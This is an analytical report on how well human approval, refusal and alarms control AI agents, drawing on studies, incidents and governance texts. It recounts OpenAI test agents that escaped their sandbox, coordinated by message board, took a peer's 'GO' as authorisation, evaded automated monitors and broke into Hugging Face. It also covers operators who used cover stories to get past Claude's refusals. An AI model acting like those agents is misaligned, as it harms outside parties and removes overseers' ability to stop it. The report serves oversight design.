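An agent can leak secrets even when it sends data only to an approved destination. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran small experiments in which an agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, and hostile instructions told it to include a secret. Blocking the network stopped both the leaks and the legitimate uploads. Allowing requests to the approved service restored the uploads but also let the secrets through.

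Checking the contents as well helped, but a check for known sensitive text missed some altered versions. Requiring the report to match an approved text exactly stopped the attacks, but also rejected harmless reports with slightly different formatting. When the researchers made the rule ignore those differences, it accepted the harmless reports and still blocked the attacks. This works for a standard report, but not for a new email, which has no approved text to match.

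An agent can also send too much data to an approved recipient. In July 2026, a security researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, was sending developers' entire repositories to the company's cloud storage. The uploads included passwords, old versions of the code and files that users had told the tool not to open, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*. The researcher calculated that the tool uploaded about 27,800 times as much data as the task required. Developers who used the tool had accepted that xAI would receive some of their code, so a rule that checked only the recipient might have allowed the uploads, but a size limit could have stopped them.

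Other disclosures are harmful only because of the relationship between the people involved. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) cites an agent that answered an email from a user's manager and mentioned that the user was talking to other companies about a new job. The manager is a normal recipient and nothing in the message looks like a password, so the user would be the best person to catch the disclosure.

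Zhang and colleagues tested whether users notice sensitive information in an agent's draft. They gave each of 300 people one of six situations, such as a therapist posting about recovery treatment, and asked them to write a message. Participants then compared their own draft with an agent's, which always contained sensitive information. The researchers pointed out that information only after the comparison, and then asked how harmful it would be to share it.

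In 15.7% of cases, participants' own drafts disclosed information in a way they later judged harmful. The rate rose to 38.4% when the researchers instead counted the agent's message for everyone who preferred it, and to 55.0% when they also did so for those who liked both equally. Participants often said they chose a message for its tone or catchy wording. Only 28.3% chose their own, more discreet draft and mentioned privacy as a reason.

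The researchers deliberately selected messages with leaks, the models are old, and participants were choosing the better message rather than deciding whether to block one. But people approving an agent's email will often also be judging how well it is written, so it might help to ask them separately whether the data should be shared. *AOHP* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, proposes prompts that show where the data came from, why the agent needs it, where it will go and what will result.

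The table compares a list of trusted destinations with a person who reads the prompt. The entries for the person are judgements based on the studies above.

| Transfer | List of trusted destinations | Attentive person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal report to a public site | Blocks it | Probably refuses if the prompt names the site |
| Password hidden in a report to an approved service | Allows it | May notice if the prompt shows the contents |
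| Job search mentioned to the user's manager | Allows it | Could notice, but often wouldn't |
| Code that the company wants to publish | Blocks it | Can make an exception |

### Predicting what a user would share

If people find these decisions tiring, software could learn to make them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to decide 20 times each whether an imaginary assistant could share their data. For example, the assistant might need a passport number to book a flight. Participants could say yes or no for that occasion, or choose "always" or "never". A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't require.

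Participants often misjudged what data to share. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and refused 62.5% of the time when they realised it wasn't.

The researchers then built a model to predict each person's "always" and "never" answers from their background, their past decisions, and the choices of similar people.

| Past decisions available | Correct predictions | Refused data that the model would have shared |
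| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| From 1–4 requests | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| From 4–16 requests | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A few past decisions clearly help, but a program that shared everything would have been right slightly more often than 66.9% of the time, because about 69% of the answers were "always". That program would also have shared every item that people wanted to keep private. Companies should therefore judge software that predicts these decisions by the last column. Even with the most history, the model would have shared about one in seven of the items people had refused to share.

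Sharing data by mistake is usually worse than refusing by mistake, because the user can quickly correct a refusal. When the model acted only on requests it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only about a quarter of the requests and left the rest to the user. The test also excluded one-time approvals and refusals, which may be the cases where people most wanted to keep control.

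The results support letting an agent make some choices for users, such as whether a music app can see what they listen to, because participants largely agreed about that kind of data. An agent should keep asking about passports, bank details and account passwords, because participants disagreed about these and a wrong guess would do more damage. The model predicts what a user would allow, which may be more than the task needs.

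### Data that leaves in small pieces

An agent can leak a lot of data through transfers that are each acceptable. Suppose a company has 1,000 customer records and a rule lets an agent retrieve 20 at a time. The agent can retrieve all of them in 50 permitted requests. A person approving each request would probably not stop this either, because the fiftieth request looks much like the first.

One solution is to make permission depend on what the agent has already done. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent that has read confidential material either can't send anything outside for the rest of the session or must ask the user first. This stops small leaks as well as large ones, but it can also block or delay ordinary work, such as emailing a supplier later in the same session.

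In *FactGate*, Wu (2026) proposes keeping a running total instead. A person approves a task along with a limit on how many distinct facts it may release from a database. If the limit in the customer example were 100 records, the agent would have to stop after five requests. The agent can request the same records again without using up more of the limit, and any other agents it enlists share that limit. The system holds back each result until it has updated the total.

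The limit applies only to what the database releases, so someone could still work out more from the answers. If a salary is a whole number below 65,536, 16 yes-or-no questions of the form "Is it more than this?" are enough to identify it exactly. FactGate limits such questions, but its default allowance would permit these 16. Each new task also gets a new allowance, so an agent could collect more every day if somebody kept approving tasks. The prototype handled only 55% of 40 queries written by AI models, and a query cost at least 20 times as much as asking the database directly.

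Limits of this kind can also interfere with the work. *PlanTwin* (2026) used up its disclosure allowances in a session of 58 tasks. Its overall planning score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but its score for coding tasks fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because those tasks kept returning to the same material. An attacker could also use up an allowance on purpose to block legitimate work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends referring further requests to the owner once an allowance runs out. The owner is then asked whether an agent that has already received 100 records should get more, which is a much better prompt than the fiftieth request for 20.

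### Approval after the copy has left

Once a recipient has a copy of the data, refusing approval can only limit what they do with it. The GTG-1002 hackers, for instance, did their final review after Claude had downloaded and sorted the victim's data, so the review mainly determined what they kept.

The same is true when the recipient cooperates. After Grok Build's uploads were discovered, SpaceXAI promised to delete the data it had collected, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Deletion can prevent future misuse, but customers have to trust that the company found every copy and that nobody had already used one. Developers whose passwords were uploaded may still need to change them, which isn't possible for leaked information such as a medical history.

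## Whether a refusal or an alarm stops the agent

A refusal controls an agent only if it prevents the refused action. The experiments described so far measured how often people refuse, mostly on the assumption that a refusal would work.

Stopping an agent that is already working is harder. An agent waits at an approval prompt, so a slow answer only delays the work, but after an alarm it keeps going until somebody stops it. In June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its own agents two weeks before they broke into another company. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the agents.

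### What happens after someone clicks "Reject"

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models and the software around them obey human decisions. The researchers gave three models 100 cases each in a simulated shop, with tasks such as cancelling orders and changing addresses. Each case ran twice from the same starting point, once with a scripted user approving a particular action and once with the user rejecting it. The researchers then checked the shop's records rather than relying on the agent's account of what it had done.

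None of the 300 rejected actions took place. The agents left 7 of the 300 approved jobs unfinished. In one, the agent had permission to make two cancellations but made the first and asked again about the second. Not all seven were mistakes, since one agent had found a price difference and asked the user to confirm it.

The researchers also pressured the models to ignore a rejection, for example by making the task urgent or leaving an older, broader approval in the conversation. The models obeyed all 72 of those rejections as well. With only 100 rejections per model in the main test, a model's true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%, but these models clearly obey most refusals shown to them.

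An agent that only partly carries out an approved action can do as much damage as one that ignores a refusal. If someone approves cancelling two mistaken payments and the agent cancels only one, the other still goes out.

The frameworks that developers use to build agents were less reliable than the models. In 336 of 672 approved runs, CrewAI recorded the approval and resumed but never went back to the approved step, though all 672 rejections held. Once the researchers had repaired CrewAI's bookkeeping, all 672 approved actions went through. In Google's framework, when two approvals arrived in one reply, only one action went ahead. Both experiments repeated a small set of tasks, so the figures describe particular faults, not how often approvals are lost in practice.

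A fault in a third framework, Agno, was more dangerous. In a simulated bank, the user approved a transfer, then withdrew the approval before the transfer was made and approved a different one. The software made the first transfer anyway in all four tests with each model. It had stored the first approval separately from the conversation and acted on it before processing the user's new message.

Deng and colleagues also examined 100 public workflows for n8n, a tool that connects apps so they can pass work to one another. Of these, 59 allowed a fair comparison between approving and rejecting, and 4 carried out the protected action after a rejection. One of the four sent a reply to a customer, another queued a video for production and a third published a social media post, all without checking whether the person had approved. The fourth followed its rejection path correctly, then recorded the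 item's status as "Approved". Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it.

The enforcement rate across the 59 workflows was therefore 93%, with a plausible range of about 84% to 97%. The researchers picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so the rate in companies' own systems could be quite different. The average also hides how consistent these failures are, because a workflow that never checks the approver's answer will ignore every refusal, while a tired approver still catches some harmful requests. All four faulty workflows contained an approval step, so a company that checked only for its presence would have passed them.

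### Tying each decision to a pending action

To fix this, Deng and colleagues propose attaching each decision to specific actions and tracking it until the system's own records show the result. Suppose a manager approves a payment to one supplier and rejects a payment to another. The software would list the approved payment as pending and the rejected one as forbidden. It would remove the approved payment from the list only when the bank's records showed that the money had been sent, whatever the agent reported. If the manager changed the decision before then, the new decision would replace the old one everywhere, including any approval the framework had stored.

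The record would also include the conditions of the approval. In another bank test, the user approved a transfer only if enough money stayed in reserve. A second payment then used up the reserve, and the software made the transfer anyway. The software would have had to check the balance again immediately before the transfer to prevent this.

When something goes wrong, the researchers compare what the person decided, what the agent requested, what the software ran and what changed. The first mismatch shows what to repair. If the agent never requested an approved payment, the problem is in the model or the information it received. If the agent requested the payment but the software didn't run it, the problem is in the framework.

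Better instructions to the model may also help a little. When the researchers restated exactly which action the user had approved, GPT-6.1-Sol completed all 150 approved runs, compared with 142 before. Those runs covered only 30 tasks, though, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Checking the result afterwards is too late if a customer has already read the message. A company would do better to test a workflow for such faults before using it, by replacing the email service or the bank with a dummy, clicking "Reject" and seeing whether anything arrives. This test takes minutes and would have exposed all four faulty n8n workflows.

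### When users interrupt an agent

People can also stop an agent that hasn't asked them anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. *The Data Is In, and It's Weird* (2026) gives the rates as about 9% for experienced users and 5% for new ones.

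Someone who approves every action can refuse at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may therefore have replaced refusals with interruptions, which fits Anthropic's description of them as letting Claude work and "intervening only when needed". The figures don't show that they prevented more harm. A user might interrupt because the agent is doing something tedious, or because they forgot to mention something. People who keep using the product for months may also have differed from other users from the start.

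Interrupting an agent works only while somebody is watching. Half of the agent's turns, the stretches of work between a user's messages, lasted about 45 seconds or less, which a user can easily watch. Among the longest turns, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Few people will watch a screen closely for that long, and a destructive command can finish in a second.

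The agent can also stop by itself. According to a blog post on the study, *Claude Code Auto Mode*, it paused to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it. As with plan mode, these pauses help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

When a company runs thousands of agents at once, nobody can watch them all. Stopping one then depends on an alarm, the person who receives it, and whether that person is allowed to shut the agent down.

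### How OpenAI's agents kept running

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the agents in an isolated environment and switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Without being told to, the agents found ways to communicate with one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

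The table lists the main human decisions, as described in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What people at OpenAI had noticed | What they did | What they were missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No stop reported | How the behaviour would develop |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | Advised that stopping the run wasn't required | Apparently, that agents had taken over an internal service the day before |
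| 5–6 July | An outage of that service, and evidence of the takeover | Took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, closed the known holes and rebuilt it | The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board |
| 7 July | A repaired service | Restarted the hacking tests | That the agents could get out another way |
| 11–13 July | Nothing | Nothing | That the agents were inside Hugging Face |
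| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | The connection to Hugging Face, which they found the next day |

This account comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour but not the company's response, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI has an interest in how its staff appear, though much of what it disclosed is unflattering.

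The people who investigated the alert of 27 June had traced the activity to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI doesn't explain why the investigators advised against stopping the run. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack things, so they may have thought the test was working as intended. They should still have been worried, because the internal service the agents were hacking was not one of the test's targets.

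The May observation would have made the June alert look much worse, because it showed that some agents had already reached the internet. OpenAI doesn't say whether the staff on call in June had heard about it. It does say that the leaders responsible for the July response, who were deciding whether it was safe to continue, didn't know about the message board or how significant the communication between agents was. At least two groups of employees had seen the board by then.

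An outage, rather than a decision, finally interrupted the agents. Their heavy use of the internal service made it unavailable late on 4 July. Over the next two days, staff closed the holes they had found, and rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board. Staff restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet through a different weakness, and they had a new message board later that day.

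The restart was the best opportunity for human control in the episode. The responders had evidence of a serious takeover, and a longer pause would only have delayed the research. But they seem to have treated the takeover as a set of security holes to close. Closing a hole stops an agent that would have stumbled on it, but does much less to stop agents that persistently look for another. Before restarting the agents, someone who knew about both the May and June observations would have had good reason to ask why the agents kept getting out.

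No alarm reached the people running OpenAI's tests during the intrusion, so no one there had the chance to decide whether to stop it. The company had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that it wasn't running on these evaluations. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. No one could have approved each action at that rate, but someone who knew about the intrusion could have stopped it by shutting down the tests.

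Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week later. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected its data.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans. A person reading the message board in the second week of July would probably have understood quickly that something was wrong.

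Some agents paused before going further, then took permission from one another. In an example OpenAI published, an agent recognised in its reasoning that its task didn't cover harming an outside company's systems, and it held off. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. No person had given either agent the authority to approve anything. A harness that accepts approvals therefore has to check who sent them.

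### How long an alarm can wait

The events of 19 July show what a slow response can cost. These times are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report:

- **12:03:** A monitoring tool raised the alert.
- **14:43:** Agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.
- **15:59:** Agents took control of the machine underneath their isolated environment.
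- **17:37:** Responders began stopping the tests.

If the responders had stopped everything within two and a half hours of the alert, the agents wouldn't have read the secrets. That is a short time to investigate an unfamiliar alarm on a Sunday, and they had to find out which of the company's many tests was responsible.

Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted, responders to its most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. If the 12:03 alert had paged someone immediately under this rule, the pause would have been due at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

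The rule also changes what happens when people aren't sure. In June, the staff on call let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to stop it unless they could show that nothing was wrong. This is sensible for an internal test, because the company can resume the test a day later but can't undo a break-in. The rule would be harder to apply to an agent that runs a hospital's appointment system, where stopping also does harm.

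The rule could still fail because of alarm fatigue. Responders who get several false alarms a week may learn to find a reason to dismiss one within half an hour. OpenAI is also working on software that would automatically end a test when nobody answers, but this wouldn't help when a responder dismisses an alarm too easily.

A responder also needs the authority to act. OpenAI says the staff on call in June "advised" that a stop wasn't required, but doesn't say who made the final decision. Its plan now includes clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules are probably as useful as another alarm, because an engineer who isn't sure they're allowed to halt an expensive experiment is likely to wait for someone senior.

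Ordering a shutdown doesn't ensure that everything stops, either. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked new ones the next day. By 23 July it had reported that all work involving that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. It is developing tools that can find and halt every test of a given kind across the company.

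OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, and a known pattern is easier to recognise than a new one. The people paged could also have made the same judgement as their colleagues did in June.

### What the AI provider can stop

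When the person running an agent intends harm, someone else has to stop the agent. The model's provider is well placed to do this because its model can decline requests, its monitoring can detect patterns of abuse, and it can close the account. None of these measures protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI was both the provider and the operator and had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

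A model's refusal usually stops one request, after which the user can try another. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who ran a propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic. The operator wanted to name real people as militants to provoke security forces into acting against them. When Claude refused to name them, the operator switched to attributing the claims to anonymous sources. Claude also objected to the political criteria for scoring the staff's articles, but the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. Claude's refusal to name people may still have protected them, but the campaign continued.

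Closing accounts ends more of the activity, but only after the provider has noticed it. In the GTG-1002 case, the operators used a cover story to get past Claude's refusals and were detected because the attack was sustained. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

Anthropic faced a trade-off during those ten days. If it had banned the first suspicious account immediately, the hackers would have known they had been found and could have moved to accounts Anthropic didn't yet know about. But leaving an account open gave them more time to use it. Since Claude could break into a network within hours, one extra working day could have been enough for another intrusion. Anthropic hasn't published when it closed each account or what the hackers did in the meantime, so we can't tell how much the investigation harmed their victims.

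A provider can sometimes act before anyone else could, because propaganda campaigns often use an AI model to plan and write their material. Anthropic may therefore see a campaign while it is still being prepared, whereas a social media company sees it only after publication. In one case, Anthropic removed the account behind about 70 fake news websites before they had built a real audience, though they had already published at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic can't see what happens to the material once it leaves its platform.

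Bans also apply to accounts, and the people behind them can return. Operators have used foreign phone numbers to hide their identities, changed accounts regularly and bought access through other services. The activist who used stolen keys to attack European political parties had software that rotated among the keys, so losing one would have made little difference. If a provider closes the wrong account, a legitimate customer loses access to their own agents.

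A ban also leaves attackers with the rest of their tools. According to Anthropic, several groups used attack frameworks that anyone can download. GTG-50020 ran one behind its own gateway, the software that passes an agent's requests to a model. After a ban, an operator with this setup could point the gateway at another company's model and continue with the same instructions and records. The second company would then have to detect the operation from scratch, unless the first had shared what it knew.

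Providers have no such control over a model that people run on their own computers. The developer can train it to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but anyone who downloads it can train those refusals away. No company sees the requests, and there is no account to close. The developer also can't recall the copies if it later finds the model is more dangerous than it thought. In August 2026, OpenAI expected many other models, including open-source ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

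Defenders use such models too. Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open-source model offered a defensive solution during the Hugging Face incident, when an American company's models attacked another American company.

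## What laws and governance proposals ask of human approval

Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have begun to set rules for human control of AI systems. Most of these rules either list the actions that need a person's approval or require that a person be able to step in. They give much less guidance on how to check whether that person would refuse a harmful action.

### The main texts and their status

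The only binding law among them is the European Union's AI Act (2024). Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, but it doesn't apply yet. Six days before it was due to start on 2 August 2026, an amending regulation took effect and postponed it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. According to National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products, the law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028.

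The Act has no separate category for agents, so Article 14 covers an agent only if it does work the Act classes as high-risk. That would normally include an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), last updated in June, is guidance for companies from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes ten principles for managing agents, one of them on human oversight. IMDA helped organise the Consensus, so any agreement between the two texts is not independent confirmation.

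In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still gathering views on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how to tie an agent's identity to the person who authorises its actions. It received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, links to a summary of the comments but still gives the status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST's related blog post *Back to the Future*, which shares two authors with the paper, warns against relying too heavily on human approval.

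Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Much of this advice is older than today's agents. In 2023, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* already recommended that users approve actions too important to risk getting wrong, such as large, irreversible payments. It also warned that people who have to approve many actions quickly can't think properly about each one.

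| Question | EU AI Act, Article 14 | IMDA | Singapore Consensus | NIST | OpenAI, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which actions need approval? | None in general, but two people must confirm a biometric match | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any the user chooses | Depends on risk, reversibility and sensitivity | No rule yet | Those too costly to get wrong |
| Who approves? | People assigned to oversee the system | Someone with training and knowledge of the subject | A person, with AI assistance in some cases | Under study | Usually the user |
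| What must they see? | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | A short request that makes the risk clear | An understandable account of the agent's plan and actions | No rule yet | Enough context to understand the consequences |
| Must anyone test the approval? | No | Recommended, using refusal rates and response times | Only the agent's reliability | No rule yet | No |
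| What follows a refusal? | People must be able to override, reverse or stop the system | Software should enforce approvals, and block actions if the approval system fails | The agent must be unable to tamper with a stop | No rule yet | The user must be able to shut the agent down |
| Rates addressed | Mainly enforcement, partly catch rate | All three | Mainly coverage and enforcement | Catch rate, through a warning about fatigue | All three, in general terms |

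Microsoft's draft is more about how the model itself should behave than about a company's approval procedure. It matters mainly for enforcement, because it requires models to accept being shut down.

### Which actions reach a person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that the system wait for their approval. A company could give an employee a screen and a stop button while its agent acts without pausing. Whether that counted as effective oversight would depend on the system's risks and autonomy, because the Act requires oversight measures to be proportionate to both.

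The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. If each person independently caught half of the false matches, together they would catch 75%. They would catch fewer if the same lookalikes fooled both.

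IMDA goes further by naming kinds of action that should wait for approval. One is unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Checking for unusual behaviour can catch a problem nobody thought to list, but it misses harm that looks ordinary, like the email to the auditor with the wrong rows attached.

Companies still have to decide which agent actions need approval, and the framework's case studies show that these decisions can be debatable. Dayos, an automation company, scored its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a sample of the requests handled without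 an engineer.

The automated group includes password resets and access requests, which Dayos considers fully reversible. The company can withdraw someone's access, but that doesn't undo what they have already read. The user who made the request also confirms the agent's proposal, and they are the wrong person to judge whether they should have access. Dayos may have another check for this, but the case study doesn't mention one.

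In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. This seems backwards, since a shell command can do anything a file edit can and much more. Tencent partly compensates by requiring new approval when a previously approved command looks suspicious.

A human checkpoint can also leave out the people most likely to be harmed. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, has recruiters decide at the shortlisting and final selection stages and lets them override its agents' rankings. But if a recruiter looks only at the top 20 of 500 applicants, nobody reviews the 480 rejections, including any good candidates the agents ranked too low. The EU classes recruitment as a high-risk use of AI, so companies there will have to consider this gap before December 2027.

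### What approvers see and who checks them

IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and avoid long logs, but to include useful details such as the risk or a confidence score. In the experiment on forbidden workflows, people approved fewer harmful requests when they saw a full log than when they saw a short description, so brevity helps only if the request still includes the right facts. A confidence score could mislead if the agent produced it.

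A request for human input can itself be dangerous. NIST warns that an agent can use one to ask for a password, which would let it impersonate the user. It also compares constant access requests to the fatigue attacks on sign-in prompts described earlier. One remedy it mentions is a "flight plan", a set of actions that the user approves together in advance. This would reduce the number of prompts, but like any approved plan, it works only if something keeps the agent to it.

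IMDA recommends tracking how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or a very short response time may indicate that they are approving actions without properly reviewing them.

These measures are easy to collect and can expose extreme cases, such as someone who approves 300 requests in five minutes. They are poor evidence about everyone else because even a perfect approver rejects few requests when harmful ones are rare. A manager who treats a low rejection rate as a problem gives the approver a reason to reject harmless requests. Response times can also look normal when people aren't checking, as in the sign-in experiment with matching codes.

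Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This is meant to improve overseers' attention, but the article doesn't require companies to measure it, and overseers who know about the bias may still have it.

### What the rules require after a refusal

Under Article 14, an overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to stop the system safely. This suits a system that produces a credit score, because a bank employee can ignore the score before anything happens. It suits an agent less well, because an overseer can't reverse an email containing medical records once the agent has sent it.

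IMDA recommends enforcing approvals through software where possible, rather than through instructions in the agent's prompt. It also recommends blocking an action if the approver can't be reached or if no approval policy covers that action. Its advice for the agent OpenClaw includes testing the restrictions and human checks before deployment by attempting forbidden actions.

Stopping an action can leave half-finished work and damage behind. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects. That could be the company using the agent, the platform it runs on, or both, so they would need to agree in advance who is responsible.

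An agent that is denied approval may also look for another way to get the same result. Microsoft's draft code requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would help in cases like the one where an agent hit a login error and started searching for other people's keys. But it depends on how well models learn the rule in training, so the software still has to block the other routes.

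### How an oversight rule can protect a bad system

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green compared 41 policies with research on how people work with algorithms. The policies depended on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's errors, but the research suggested that people mostly can't do this reliably.

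If the assumption is wrong, a human check may be worse than useless. A government agency might get permission to let a faulty algorithm decide who receives benefits by promising that an official will review each decision. If the official then approves nearly everything, the promise has let the agency use a system it couldn't otherwise have justified. The same could happen when a company gives an AI agent access to its live database because "a human approves every change".

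Adding a human who approves decisions without really reviewing them can also remove legal protection. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows them, it generally gives the person affected a right to human intervention. A company might therefore add such an approver and claim that its decisions are no longer solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

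In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish objects that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for an outcome they had little control over. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information, and much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

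An employee who clicks "allow" on an agent's 80th request of the day is in a similar position, with far less training. Booth and colleagues ask how to ensure "non-repudiation", meaning that nobody can later deny having authorised an action. Such a record can prove that an employee clicked, but not that they had the information or time to make a sensible decision. NIST partly accepts this, writing that thoughtless approvals undermine the accountability they were meant to provide.

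Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification. A private company is unlikely to hold a public review of its coding agent, but its board, insurer or regulator could demand the same evidence.

### Reasons to keep human approval anyway

One reply to Green is that approval is useful for accountability even if it catches few mistakes. Without a named approver, a company can blame the model, and its employees may not know who has the authority to say no. OpenAI's account of the June alert about its agents shows the problem, since it doesn't identify who made the final decision to let the tests continue.

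This argument works only if blame reaches the people who designed the checkpoint. IMDA holds organisations accountable for their agents and divides the duties among executives, product teams, security teams and users. Approval records could help by including what the prompt showed, how long the approver had and how many other requests they handled that day. If an employee approved a deletion after 200 prompts that displayed only raw commands, these details would help trace the blame to the people who set up the prompts.

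Another response is contestability, which means that people affected by a decision can challenge it. Suppose software rejects a job applicant because it misread the date of their degree. A recruiter approving 500 decisions might never notice. If the applicant complains, the recruiter knows where to look and can probably fix the mistake in minutes. So people may handle appeals well even if they are poor at approving decisions.

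An appeal can help only if the victim knows about the decision and the harm can be undone. Appeals therefore suit hiring and lending much better than data leaks. The customers whose keys leaked through Vercel had no chance to object beforehand, and an appeal afterwards couldn't make the keys secret again.

The reply that takes Green's evidence most seriously is to keep human approval for a few kinds of action and test whether it works for them. A company could occasionally send reviewers a realistic but fake harmful request, which does nothing if approved, to see whether they reject it. Airports test screeners in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags.

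A useful estimate takes time to get. If an approver catches 18 of 20 planted requests, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. With 45 of 50, the range narrows to about 79% to 96%. At one test a week, getting 50 results would take about a year. The tests also make harmful requests more common, which probably keeps approvers more alert, so a company couldn't assume that the catch rate would stay the same after testing stopped.

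Planted requests test approvers only on the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant, but the results are still much closer to what a regulator needs to know than a rejection rate is. Testing would also give approvers some protection, because a company whose own tests showed that approvers caught only 20% of planted requests could hardly blame an employee for missing the next harmful one.

### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

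The Singapore Consensus recommends giving agents more autonomy as they prove reliable. A company would start with frequent approvals, collect data on how the agent performs, and drop some of the approvals if it does well. This reduces the time people spend reviewing work that is nearly always fine. Experienced Claude Code users already do this informally when they stop approving each action.

It works well for common mistakes. If an agent files 2,000 expense claims and gets six wrong, the company has a reasonable idea of the error rate and can decide whether to accept it. Rare harms are much harder, because a clean record may only mean that the agent hasn't done enough yet. When none of an agent's first n actions was harmful, the highest rate of harm that is still plausible, using the usual 95% standard, is roughly

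**3 ÷ n**

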